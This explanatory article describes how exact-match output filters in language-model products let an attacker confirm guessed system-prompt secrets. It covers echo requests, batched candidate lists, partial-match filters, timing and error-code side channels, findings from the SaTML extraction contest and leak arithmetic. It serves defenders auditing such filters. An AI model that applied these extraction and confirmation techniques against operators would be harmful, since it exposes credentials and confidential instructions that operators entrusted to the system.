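# How a defence can confirm a guessed secret: exact-match checks as a side channel in language models

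## Secrets held by a model, and how a guess gets confirmed

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Many chatbots and other products built on these models hold something their users should not learn, such as a password, an access key or confidential instructions. A common safeguard is a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks any reply containing the secret. Even when the filter keeps the secret from getting out, an attacker can use it to confirm a guess by getting the model to repeat the guess and seeing whether the reply is blocked.

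### What operators hide, and how they guard it

Whoever runs the product (the operator) steers the model with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages and that the user often cannot see. A typical system prompt sets the model's role and tone, describes the tools it may use and limits the subjects it may discuss.

Sometimes the whole prompt is confidential because it is most of the product. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) describes services built on publicly available models, which anyone who obtains the prompt can roughly replicate. People even trade prompts on marketplaces. In other cases, only one item in the prompt is sensitive. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of OWASP's widely used list of security risks, names access keys, database credentials and internal rules, and gives the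 example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit. In another of its scenarios, the prompt holds the credentials for a tool that the model operates. Operators may put them there because the model needs them to log in and the prompt is a convenient place to store them. "Secret" here means any string or fact that the operator has given to the system and wants hidden from users.

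OWASP advises against this entirely. The 2026 edition of its list widened the entry and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, renamed it "hidden context exposure". Developers should assume that users can discover anything in the hidden text and should keep credentials out of it, according to SC Media's summary, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Operators who put a secret there anyway have three usual layers of defence.

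The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the secret. This is weak because the model receives the operator's instructions and the user's messages as one stream of text and has to infer which parts carry authority. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested this defence in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They gave each of 363 models a 16-character code, with orders never to reveal it in any form and not to confirm or deny guesses about it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into printing the code, and 296 models did. Another 17 could not take part for technical reasons. The remaining 50 did not disclose the code, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A single disclosure counted as a failure, so the result shows that most of these models can leak but gives little evidence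 of how often they would. The result for the 50 models that held out is weaker evidence, because it covers only the approaches the agent tried.

The second layer is an output filter, a program that inspects the reply and may block or change it. The simplest version runs an exact-match check, which triggers only when the reply contains the secret character for character. This check is fast and takes little compute, and nothing in the user's message can change its rule. But it misses the secret if the model spells it backwards, encodes it or spreads it over several lines.

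A second language model can act as another filter and catch some of those disguises, but it costs more to run, makes mistakes, and can be fooled by a persistent user much as the first model can. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in guarding and stealing secrets where all three layers were the standard defences. A defended model is a language model together with its protective instructions and filters.

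### A blank reply that gives the answer

Suppose a defended model's secret is the code K7M2QX. Its output filter runs an exact-match check and replaces any reply containing the code with an empty one. A user has two candidates for the secret, R4T9BW and K7M2QX. She makes an echo request, which asks the model to repeat text she supplies.

She first asks the model to write R4T9BW. The filter finds no match, so the string appears on her screen. Then she asks for K7M2QX. The model writes it too, but the filter finds a match and blanks the reply. A dropped connection could also cause a blank reply, so a careful user tries both strings a few more times. If R4T9BW always appears and K7M2QX never does, she can conclude that K7M2QX is the secret.

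The logic fits in one line. Write *s* for the secret, *r* for the model's reply before filtering and *F* for the filter:

*F(r)* = an empty reply if *r* contains *s*, and *r* otherwise.

A successful echo request makes *r* equal to the candidate *g*. The user therefore sees an empty reply exactly when *g* contains the secret *s*. If *g* and *s* have the same length, this happens exactly when *g* = *s*.

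Nothing in this system malfunctioned. No reply containing the code reached the user, as the operator intended, and the model only copied what she had typed, as it would have done with no secret in its prompt. The filter created the difference she exploited. Without it, both strings would have come back unchanged, and comparing them would have taught her nothing. But removing the filter would not fix the problem, because a user who talked the model into printing the code could then read it.

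The system prompt that Serpa and colleagues used forbade the model to confirm or deny guesses, but this instruction does not reliably prevent the leak. A model that obeys by declining every guess, right or wrong, never sends the filter anything to match. But a request to copy six characters does not look much like a guess. If the model treats it as ordinary copying, the string reaches the filter, which can still confirm the guess because the instruction applies only to the model.

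The same thing happens with secrets longer than a code. In *PromptKeeper*, a proposal for protecting system prompts, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) describe an attacker who makes up a system prompt and induces the model to repeat it. If the service refuses, the attacker can infer that the made-up text contains something from the real prompt. They also reproduced the effect in an experiment.

### Extraction and confirmation

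Attackers often have a short list of possible secrets and lack only a way to choose from it, which a yes or no on each guess provides. Guessing without such a list is much slower. The user in the example already had the right code, but if she had started from nothing, she would have faced about 2.2 billion possible codes of six capital letters and digits, and getting a yes or no on each would have been slow.

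An attacker usually needs both extraction, which means getting the secret out of the system, and confirmation, which means learning that a candidate is right, because language models make things up. A model asked for its hidden instructions may produce a fluent, well-organised set that bears no relation to the real ones, and a model pressed for a code may invent one of the right length. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty. They argue that an attack needs a way to tell a real extraction from an invention, since models write prompts about as plausible as those people write.

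Their own method was to send each service up to 105 differently worded requests for its prompt and compare the results, reasoning that separate attempts were unlikely to produce the same invented text. They then trained a small model on 16,000 such extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an attempt contained, based on how well it matched the others. Precision for high estimates exceeded 90% on the models they highlighted, except for the older Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%. This method still gives only a probability. When the secret is a short code and the operator blanks exact matches, an attacker can confirm a guess more firmly by asking the model to repeat it once or twice.

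Agreement between attempts can also point to the wrong string if the operator has planted a decoy, a false secret meant to leave an attacker unsure which string is real. The model may give out the same decoy on every attempt. An attacker can still identify the real secret by testing each string against the filter, if the filter reacts to the real secret and lets the decoy through.

Those results are from 2023, and the prompts have changed since. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that extraction attacks do worse as system prompts grow longer and more structured, and worse still when the service shows only part of its output. This probably makes confirmation more useful to an attacker, who will more often be left with fragments and doubtful versions.

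Candidates need not come from anything the model discloses. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and told it to keep the PIN secret. They then asked for lists of ten random even numbers and threw out every list containing the PIN or a near copy. Every word in a model's context slightly shifts the probabilities of what it writes next, so the PIN had still slightly influenced the remaining lists. To recover it, the researchers inserted candidate PINs into the prompt one at a time and calculated how probable the observed lists would have been under each. With about 20 lists per PIN, the correct PIN ranked first out of 10,000 candidates in 24 of 50 cases and in the top five in 36.

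The technique needs the model's parameters and a close approximation of its prompt, so an ordinary user of a closed commercial service cannot apply it as it stands. The ranking leaves an attacker with five PINs and no way to tell which is right. If the same service also blanked any reply containing the PIN, the attacker could ask the model to echo each of the five and confirm the right one, provided it was on the list. This last step is a deduction, since the experiments stop at the ranking, but it requires only the blank-reply trick. A filter that looks for the PIN in replies would not have reacted to the number lists.

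### Oracles and side channels

In computer security, an oracle is any system that reveals, even unintentionally, whether a submitted guess is right. A side channel is a way of learning a secret from how a system behaves rather than from what it is meant to disclose. In the example, the side channel is the difference between a blank and a visible reply, which makes the defended model an oracle for its own code.

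The classic side channels are physical, such as the time a chip takes over a calculation or the power it draws. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to the components around a model, such as filters on its training data, inputs and outputs. By their definition, a side channel exists when an attacker who probes those components can learn significantly more than the model alone would reveal. They studied leaks of training data and other users' queries, but the definition also applies here. The model alone echoes both codes, so its replies reveal which code is real only once the filter is added. The paper draws a parallel with secure encryption that becomes vulnerable when it is deployed alongside a function for reporting errors.

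The best-known case of that kind is the padding oracle, which the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay described in 2002. Many systems encrypted messages in blocks of fixed length and filled up the last block with padding in a set pattern: one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiving server decrypted the message and returned an error if the padding was wrong. In the scheme that Vaudenay attacked, the server combined each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it, so changing a byte in the earlier block changed the matching decrypted byte in a predictable way. An attacker who did not know the text could try all 256 values for the last byte of the earlier block and send each version to the server. If a version drew no error, the last decrypted byte had almost always become 1, and simple arithmetic then gave its original value. The attacker could then repeat the process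 for each remaining byte. Recovering a block of 16 bytes this way took about 4,000 attempts at most, compared with up to 2<sup>128</sup> for guessing the whole block at once, and did not require breaking the cipher or stealing the key. A filter that reacts only to a complete secret reveals less than a padding oracle, because the attacker cannot use it to confirm one byte at a time.

### Why a refusal suits harmful content but not secrets

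The practice of blanking a reply or replacing it with a stock apology comes from content safety, where the text itself is the danger. If a model drafts instructions for making a weapon and a filter replaces them with "I cannot fulfill this request", the defence has succeeded because the user never sees the instructions. The user does learn that the filter blocked the reply, which can help someone map the filter's limits but does not reveal the instructions.

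A user can learn a secret without ever receiving the text that contains it, so a defence must block the text and reveal nothing by doing so. A refusal that appears only when a guess is right confirms the guess. Jiang and colleagues say the service should behave as if the original reply had never leaked the secret. Their system discards the leaking reply and generates a new one from a harmless dummy prompt.

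The term for what they are after is indistinguishable responses. Fix one candidate *g* and imagine two versions of the service, identical except that *g* is the secret in one and some other string is the secret in the other. For every reply *y* that the user might see, the two should produce it equally often:

P(*y* | user submits *g*, secret is *g*) = P(*y* | user submits *g*, secret is not *g*).

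With the blanking filter and a model that always echoes, the probability of an empty reply is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the largest possible difference. A service that refused every echo request, whatever the string, would have the same probability of refusal on both sides and so would confirm nothing, but it would annoy everyone who wanted text repeated for an innocent reason.

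## Finding every response that changes when the secret is quoted

To close this leak, an operator first needs to list everything a user can observe that changes when a reply contains the secret. The most obvious example is a blank reply. Other filters delete the secret, replace it with something else or send a fixed apology. A match can also affect how long a reply takes or what the system does next.

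### Why operators use exact-match filters

Operators favour exact-match filters because they take little compute and nothing a user writes can change their rule. Searching a reply for a fixed string takes milliseconds at most, whereas *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different models used as filters.

The best evidence for these filters comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets and had an agent built on the same model try to extract them. The agent sent ten attacks per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next. Extra rules in the prompt, markers around the user's text and screening of incoming messages all failed within 277 rounds. The two defences that included an output filter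 lasted all 500 rounds, and in repeat runs they counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so the lower figure may cover only one of the two defences. When they removed the filter from the defence that combined every method, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, although the severity scores were too low for any of it to have been a secret.

This experiment did not test whether an attacker could confirm a guess. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt. The scoring program counted a leak when a reply contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. These two tests are so alike that the filter would nearly always block a reply before it could count as a leak. An attack that confirmed a guess would have produced a blocked reply, which would have scored zero and counted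 as a success for the filter. Deep and colleagues mention attackers who learn from how refusals change with the input. They list this among the weaknesses of defences that rely on the model, but it also works against a filter. Their result is good evidence that a filter keeps the exact text from the user, but little evidence about whether the secret is safe.

### The SaTML contest

An earlier contest counted success differently, and every defence in it failed at least once. At SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, players tried to steal a secret code of six random letters and digits from a language model. The organisers, Debenedetti and colleagues, put the code in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B, which newer models have long since overtaken.

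In the first phase, teams wrote defences that could combine the three usual layers (instructions, a filter program and a second model), each limited to 512 characters. A model that refused everything would never reveal the secret but would be useless, so the organisers checked that the defended models could still answer questions from standard benchmarks. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

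In the second phase, teams attacked the defences. They could practise on each defence without limit while it held random secrets, and scoring began when they faced it with a fixed secret. A team that named the right code earned 1,050 points minus 50 for every chat it had opened with that defence, plus a bonus if it was among the first to succeed. Each team had ten official guesses per defence and scored nothing for that defence if all ten were wrong.

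The organisers recorded 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) ended in a correct guess. Thirty-five teams broke at least one defence, but the final scores in *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems*, a paper by three contestants (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024), imply that only one team broke the top Llama-2 defence and two broke the top GPT-3.5 defence.

The contest and the study that found zero leaks measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the contest, a team succeeded if it submitted the right code, no matter how it got the code. Attackers got models to disguise the code, for example by spelling it out or turning it into numbers, and then decoded it themselves. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring program they used would have missed many of those replies.

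Hestia, one of the winning defence teams, found that the more capable GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade but more useful to an attacker once persuaded, because it could follow complicated encoding instructions. Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, which usually produced only slight variations on the code, and filters caught these more easily. Current models are much better at such encodings, so getting a secret past an exact-match filter has probably become easier. An attacker can confirm a guess without any encoding, because the model only has to copy what the user typed.

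### Checking a code without spending a guess

Ten guesses are far too few to find a random six-character code by luck. Teams mainly used them to check a code they had already extracted, which they had reason to doubt because many defences contained decoys. Debenedetti and colleagues report that some teams used the defence itself to verify a code without using a scored attempt. Shrug Face, one of the winning attack teams, found defences that responded differently only when the reply contained the exact secret.

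The published scoring formula deducted points per chat, so a team lost no further points by running this check in a chat it had already opened. The organisers let each team check only ten codes per defence, but some filters let teams check as many as they liked.

The contest shows that the method worked in practice, but Debenedetti and colleagues do not count how often this happened. Their public dataset might yield a count. It stores each chat's secret, the attacker's messages and the reply before and after each filter, so a researcher could search for messages in which an attacker typed the true code. Some cases would be hard to classify. For example, the organisers describe attackers who extracted a code, held it back, perhaps to test whether it was a decoy, and then opened an empty chat just to submit it.

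Shrug Face also found filters that replaced individual characters of the secret. An attacker could then ask simple questions with one-letter answers to learn which characters the secret contained, without needing a complete guess.

### What each filter did on a match

Suppose again that K7M2QX is the secret and R4T9BW is a wrong guess. The user asks the model to repeat "Ticket K7M2QX is open", then "Ticket R4T9BW is open". The contest filters would have given her different kinds of evidence.

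Hestia's filter returned an empty reply and ended the session when it detected the secret or a decoy. An attacker who got an empty reply would therefore learn that the string was in the prompt, but not whether it was the real secret. The filter also caught near copies, including those with one character missing. This defeats some disguises but makes the leak worse, because an attacker who asked the model to repeat K7M2Q would also get an empty reply, and would learn that those five characters were right before guessing the sixth.

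A team called RSLLM deleted only the code from the reply, so the user would get back "Ticket is open". This is clearer evidence than a blank reply, because the remaining words show that the connection held and the model answered. If she had put twenty candidates in one message, the gap would also show which one was right, whereas a blank reply would show only that one of them was.

Khomsky and colleagues report that other teams replaced the code with a false one. This can work well against extraction, since an attacker who does not know the secret may accept the substitute. It fails against an echo request because the user knows what she typed. If she asks the model to repeat K7M2QX and receives a different string, the filter has confirmed her guess.

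A filter by the team WreckTheLine returned the user's own message whenever it found the secret or a decoy. With R4T9BW, she would receive only the sentence she had asked for, but with K7M2QX she would receive her whole message, including the instruction to repeat the sentence. The code itself would be harmless because she supplied it, but she could tell from the instruction that the filter had found a match. The two outcomes would look the same only if her message was identical to the expected reply, for instance because she had earlier told the model to copy everything she sent. The prompt also held five decoys, so a match would leave at most six possible secrets, and she could try them all with ten official guesses.

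In their own entry, Khomsky and colleagues used a filter that returned "I can't answer this question" if the reply contained the code forwards or backwards, or if the user's message contained a word for "secret" in any of several languages. A user who avoided those words would get this refusal from the filter only when the reply contained the code. Khomsky and colleagues argue for refusing the whole reply because a model may print the code next to a list of numbers that encodes it, and replacing only the code would leave the numbers in place. This is sound advice for preventing extraction, but it doesn't hide a match from the user.

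A fixed sentence is also easy to tell from a refusal the model writes itself. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences against attempts to extract a password from a model, identified refusals by looking for set phrases, some of which came from particular defences. A user can do the same after seeing a few examples.

One accepted defence quoted the user's guess. If the model's reply and the user's message both contained the code, a program wrote a sentence saying it could see the user was interested in that string. It kept the user's capitals, so it would not have corrected any that were wrong, but it wrote the sentence only if every letter and digit was right. The defence then instructed a second model to add a stock apology. In a published chat with what appears to be the same defence, only the apology reached the user. The apology alone would still confirm a guess, because the program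 triggered it only when the reply contained the code.

### Differences in timing

A reply may take longer to arrive when the secret is quoted, even if its wording doesn't change. The exact-match check itself is too fast for a user to notice, but the steps that follow a match may be slower. Jiang and colleagues' proposed system discards a leaking reply and generates another, so the user waits for two replies to be generated instead of one. This delay can reveal the match unless the service also slows down its other replies. A service that calls a second model only after a match adds that model's delay.

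Outsiders can measure such differences over the internet. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for prompt caching at 17 companies that sell access to models. A provider that caches prompts stores its intermediate results for one prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, so the reply starts sooner. The researchers collected 250 response times for prompts that should match a stored one and 250 for random prompts. They accepted a result only if the gap between the two sets had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring if caching had no effect.

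In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers they tested. At seven of those, one customer's prompt could speed up the reply to another customer. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them. The same method would work on a filter that checks for a secret, by comparing response times for the right candidate with those for a wrong one. Gu and colleagues used prompts of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which gives caching more time to save. A smaller difference in response time would take more measurements to detect.

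Exact-match filters have also produced timing differences. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) found in *Exposing the Guardrails* that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 rejected words on its blocklist within a quarter of a second but took longer to reject altered spellings of them.

An attacker may not need a precise clock. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence against cache timing attacks and tests it on SGLang, a program for running language models. In one of the attacks, the attacker submits up to 50 candidates for part of a hidden prompt at once and notes the order in which the replies return. SGLang prioritises requests that share the longest opening with cached text, so the reply to the right candidate tends to arrive early.

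The time a reply takes also reveals its length, because a model writes one token after another. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) recovered the number of tokens in a commercial model's replies over the network. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on a different graphics processor in the same server, estimates the length of another customer's replies and uses that length to infer whether the model refused. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models and showed that someone watching an encrypted connection can often identify the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the data packets.

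A user who makes an echo request can read the reply, so she does not need these methods. They matter when the attacker cannot see the reply. For example, someone could plant a candidate in a document that another person's assistant will read, then watch the traffic for signs of a blocked reply. The general danger has been known since at least 2020, when *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation*, by Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov, showed that widely used text-generation code ran a loop whose length depended on the user's text, and that another program on the same machine could measure that length.

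None of these studies timed a filter guarding a secret, so how long the delay would be in practice is unknown. Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary of research by a security company and Lancaster University, reports that outside tests detected the filter in all 162 protected systems. Timing was less reliable than error codes and canned wording, partly because models often answer hostile requests briefly even without a filter, which causes false alarms.

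### A checklist of differences outside the wording

An operator can look for these differences by running two copies of the service, one with K7M2QX as its secret and one with a different string. The tester sends both copies the same echo requests many times and records everything a user could observe. A difference confirms a guess only if it depends on which string is the secret. The record should cover the following:

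- **Delay.** Log the time to the first word and to the last, and the order in which simultaneous requests return.
- **A stream cut short.** Many services display a reply while the model is still writing it. An exact-match check cannot react until the last character of the code arrives. If the service holds nothing back, K7M2Q is already on the screen when the reply stops. Erasing the text afterwards does not help, because the user has seen where it stopped.
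- **Error codes.** A web service returns a status code with each reply and may add a field giving the reason the text ended. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates blocks by a provider's filters from refusals written by the model. Of 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, an input filter stopped 794 and the model itself refused 790. Those filters look for harmful content, but a secret filter that used its own code would identify every match.
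- **Length.** Compare the length of the visible text with the number of tokens that the service reports or bills. A blank reply with a charge for twelve tokens shows that the model wrote something and the filter removed it.
- **Capitalisation and spacing.** RSLLM turned every Llama-2 reply into lower case. This confirmed nothing, because it happened whether or not the reply contained the code. If a filter changes the capitals only after a match, the change confirms the guess. Deleting a code can also leave a double space or a stray pair of quotation marks.
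- **Tool actions.** Some models can send emails, save files or query databases. If a match stops the action, the user can check whether the email arrived. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that the number of times such a system repeats an action can reveal a secret, as can an error that occurs only when the secret meets some condition. They reason from known attacks on other software and do not measure the effect in language models.
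- **The rest of the conversation.** Hestia's filter ended the session after a match, and Khomsky and colleagues recommend refusing every later message in the same chat. The tester should follow each echo request with a harmless question. If the model stops answering only after the right string, the user can confirm her guess even when the first reply looked normal.

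## Working out what each checked guess gives away

A visible difference between a match and a miss helps attackers far more when they have few possibilities left to check. Someone who has narrowed a PIN down to five possibilities needs at most four checks to find the right one, whereas someone who knows only that a code has six characters could keep checking for centuries. In most cases, simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much a check helps. For the rest, password checkers are a close parallel, since they also reveal to anyone whether a guess is right.

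### The chance of hitting the secret

Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any of *N* strings, and the filter reacts only to the complete secret. An attacker who checks *n* different strings has this chance of finding it:

P(match) = *n*/*N*.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker who makes 100 checks has a 1% chance of finding it. At one check per second, she could try every PIN in under three hours. A random six-character code that may contain digits, capitals and small letters has 62<sup>6</sup> possible values, or about 5.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>. With 100 checks, her chance of finding it is one in 568 million, and at one check per second the search would take about 900 years on average.

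These figures assume that the operator chose the secret at random. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) proposes a simple measure that also works for predictable secrets. The vulnerability of a secret, *V*, is the probability of its most likely value, and an attacker with *m* guesses succeeds with probability at most *mV*. If one operator in five leaves the PIN at 0000, an attacker who tries 0000 first succeeds one time in five, even though there are 10,000 possible PINs.

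### Why password checkers are allowed to leak

A login page also confirms guesses, which breaks the strict rule of noninterference that nothing an outsider sees may depend on the secret. Even a rejected guess lets the user rule out one password, though few people would call this a flaw.

*Verifying secrets and relative secrecy* (Volpano and Smith, 2000) explains why it can be acceptable to reveal whether a guess is correct, as a cash machine does when a thief tries a PIN with a stolen card. Volpano and Smith devised rules for programs that may test whether a secret equals a given value. They proved that no program obeying these rules can leak the secret in polynomial time, so the number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of the secret's length. If the secret is random and long enough, such a program also has only a negligible chance of leaking it.

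Fredrikson sets out the reasoning in *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference*. A secret of *k* bits has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, and each test either confirms one value or rules one out. A program that makes fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 tests leaves at least two values untested. It behaves identically whichever of those two is the secret, so it cannot give the right answer for both. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so a program whose running time grows only polynomially with *k* will make too few tests once *k* is large enough.

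The theorem describes what happens as secrets get longer, so it does not guarantee that a four-digit PIN is safe. Fredrikson points out that for any fixed length, a short loop can try every value. The guarantee also depends on how programs run. Volpano and Smith found that programs with several parts running in step could obey the rules and still leak a secret in linear time.

A login page has to show people whether their password worked, but a product with an output filter works just as well if a user never finds out that she typed the secret.

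### Two ways to count the bits

Researchers usually measure leaks in bits. The most common measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

*H* = Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible value *x* of the secret and *p*(*x*) is the probability of that value. With *N* equally likely values, this comes to log<sub>2</sub> *N*, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates, 13.3 for a PIN and 35.7 for the six-character code. The leak is the average fall in entropy when the attacker learns the result of a check.

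Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2002), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Leakage of Confidential Data*, used this measure to analyse a single equality test. If the tested value has probability *q* of being the secret, the test leaks

*B*(*q*) = *q* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *q*)) bits.

With 64 candidates, *q* is 1/64 and a check leaks about 0.12 bits on average. One time in 64, the check finds the secret and removes all 6 bits of uncertainty. The other 63 times, it leaves 63 candidates and removes only 0.02 bits.

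Smith objected that such an average says little about whether an attacker can name the secret on her next try. He proposed using min-entropy, log<sub>2</sub>(1/*V*), which depends only on her best guess. Before any check, that guess is right with probability 1/*N*. Now let her check one string. With probability 1/*N* it matches, and she knows the secret. Otherwise she picks one of the *N* − 1 strings that remain. Her overall chance of naming the secret is

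1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × (1/(*N* − 1)) = 2/*N*.

The check has doubled her chance. Since log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1, it has leaked one bit of min-entropy.

| Secret | Equally likely values | Shannon leak of one check | Min-entropy leak of one check | Chance of naming the secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 64 | 0.12 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 32 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 5,000 |
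| Six-character code | 5.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> bits | 1 bit | 1 in 28 billion |

The min-entropy leak is the same in every row because it measures how many times larger the attacker's chance of guessing the secret becomes. Doubling a chance of one in 57 billion still leaves her almost no chance, so the figure means little without the number of candidates.

Shannon entropy helps estimate how much work a full search would take. Clark and colleagues cite James Massey's result that an attacker needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup>/4 + 1 guesses on average if *n* bits of uncertainty remain. For 64 equally likely candidates, this gives a minimum of 17, while the true average is 32.5. But the average can be high even when an attacker has a good chance of succeeding early, and min-entropy is used to measure that chance.

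One of Smith's examples shows the difference. A program takes a random 64-bit key and prints it if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. By Shannon's measure, the program leaks only about 8 of the 64 bits, yet an attacker learns the whole key one time in eight. A second program always prints only the last 9 bits of the key. Its Shannon leak is slightly larger, but the attacker's chance of guessing the whole key is only one in 2<sup>55</sup>. Min-entropy ranks the programs correctly, with leaks of about 61 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second.

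Software testers may want to know both the expected leak per run and the most that a single run could leak. Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025), in *NIFuzz*, present a tool that estimates both by running a program on many inputs. Smith shows that the min-entropy leak equals this maximum when the secret is uniformly random and the program always gives the same output for the same secret.

Neither figure can be multiplied by the number of checks to get the total leak. Ten checks of one string each raise the attacker's chance from 1/*N* to 11/*N*, so they leak log<sub>2</sub> 11, or about 3.5 bits of min-entropy, rather than 10. Working with the probabilities themselves is usually easier. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general measure, *g*-vulnerability, which can describe an attacker who has several tries or would settle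 for part of the secret. For a uniformly random secret, an attacker who makes *n* free checks and then has *m* final guesses succeeds with probability (*n* + *m*)/*N*, up to a maximum of 1.

### Knowing the letters but not the capitals

*N* is the number of strings the attacker still considers possible, which may be far smaller than the number the operator could have chosen. Suppose the secret is qRtBwZ, and an attacker has got the model to spell it out and knows the six letters in order, but not which are capitals. Each letter has two forms, so 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 candidates remain.

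With only the ten official guesses that the SaTML contest allowed, she would find the code among 64 candidates with probability 10/64, or about 16%. A filter that blanks exact matches also lets her check guesses without using up official ones. After 54 such checks without a match, ten candidates remain, and she has an official guess for each. If the number of checks is unlimited, 63 are always enough to identify the code, and she needs only one official guess.

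The operator could make the filter ignore capitals, so that the model cannot get the code past it by writing in lower case. The filter would then react to all 64 candidates alike. A blank reply would confirm that she has the right letters in the right order, which is useful if she suspected the model had made them up, but it would not show which letters are capitals. All 64 candidates would remain equally likely, so ten guesses would again give her a 16% chance of success.

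That protection also makes the code easier to find for someone who knows nothing about it. She can now rule out up to 64 codes with one check, because every mixture of capitals and small letters gives the same result. The number of strings she might have to check falls from 62<sup>6</sup> to 36<sup>6</sup>, or about 2.2 billion, which is 26 times fewer. And if the secret works however it is capitalised, as a discount code might, she can use a confirmed guess as it is.

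### Checking a whole list at once

An output filter searches the whole reply, whereas a login page tests one password at a time. If the model repeats a list of candidates, a blank reply therefore shows that the secret is among them.

To find the secret among the 64 spellings of qRtBwZ, she can start by sending a list of 32. She learns from the result which half contains the secret, then sends 16 candidates from that half, then 8, and so on. Six replies are enough to identify the secret.

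Smith explains why this is so much faster by comparing a password check with a test of whether the secret is larger than a given number. Each has two possible results and can leak one bit of min-entropy. But *k* password checks can sort the possible secrets into only *k* + 1 groups, because each check separates a single value from the rest. A well-chosen larger-than test splits the remaining values in half, so *k* of these tests can produce 2<sup>*k*</sup> groups. Sending half the list to a filter has the same effect. After three replies, the attacker's chance of naming the code is 8/64, against 4/64 if she had checked one spelling at a time. After six replies, she is certain of the code, whereas with single checks her chance would be only 7/64.

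Against a filter that deletes only the secret, a single reply containing all 64 candidates would be enough.

An operator who counts messages rather than guesses can badly underestimate the danger to a four-digit PIN. If each reply repeats 200 PINs, an attacker can cover all 10,000 in 50 replies, and she needs at most eight more to find the right one on the list that came back blank. With one guess per message, a limit of 100 messages would hold her to a 1% chance. This calculation assumes that the model copies long lists accurately and that the filter looks only for the PIN. A model that skipped items or declined the request would slow her down. Lists help much less against a random six-character code, since she would still need about 284 million replies of 200 candidates each to cover every possibility.

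### When part of the secret is enough

A whole-string check doesn't reveal whether a wrong guess is close. If K7M2QA differs from the secret by one character, the filter treats it the same as a string with nothing in common with the secret. If a system instead reacts to correct fragments, the attacker can solve the secret piece by piece, so the numbers of possibilities for each piece add instead of multiplying.

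In the worst case, she can test each character separately. A six-character code then takes at most 6 × 62 = 372 checks, compared with 57 billion for whole codes. An operator would soon notice a filter that blocked every reply containing one character of the secret, because it would block almost everything. Weaker kinds of partial matching are easier to overlook:

- **Runs of characters.** Suppose a filter blocks any three consecutive characters of the code. An attacker needs at most 62<sup>3</sup>, or 238,328, checks to find one such run. She can then drop a character from one end and try all 62 possibilities at the other, which reveals one more character at a time. The whole search takes about 239,000 checks at most.
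- **Near copies.** A filter in the SaTML contest reacted even when one character was missing. With a code drawn from 62 characters, this cuts the longest possible search from 57 billion checks to about 916 million. That is still far too many to try by hand, but it is a 62-fold reduction from a feature meant to make the filter stricter.
- **Single characters without their positions.** Some contest filters replaced individual characters of the secret wherever they appeared. Up to 62 checks would show which characters the code contains. If all six are different, they can be in 720 possible orders. Ten official guesses would give the attacker only a 1.4% chance, but a free check of the whole string would settle the order in at most 719 attempts.

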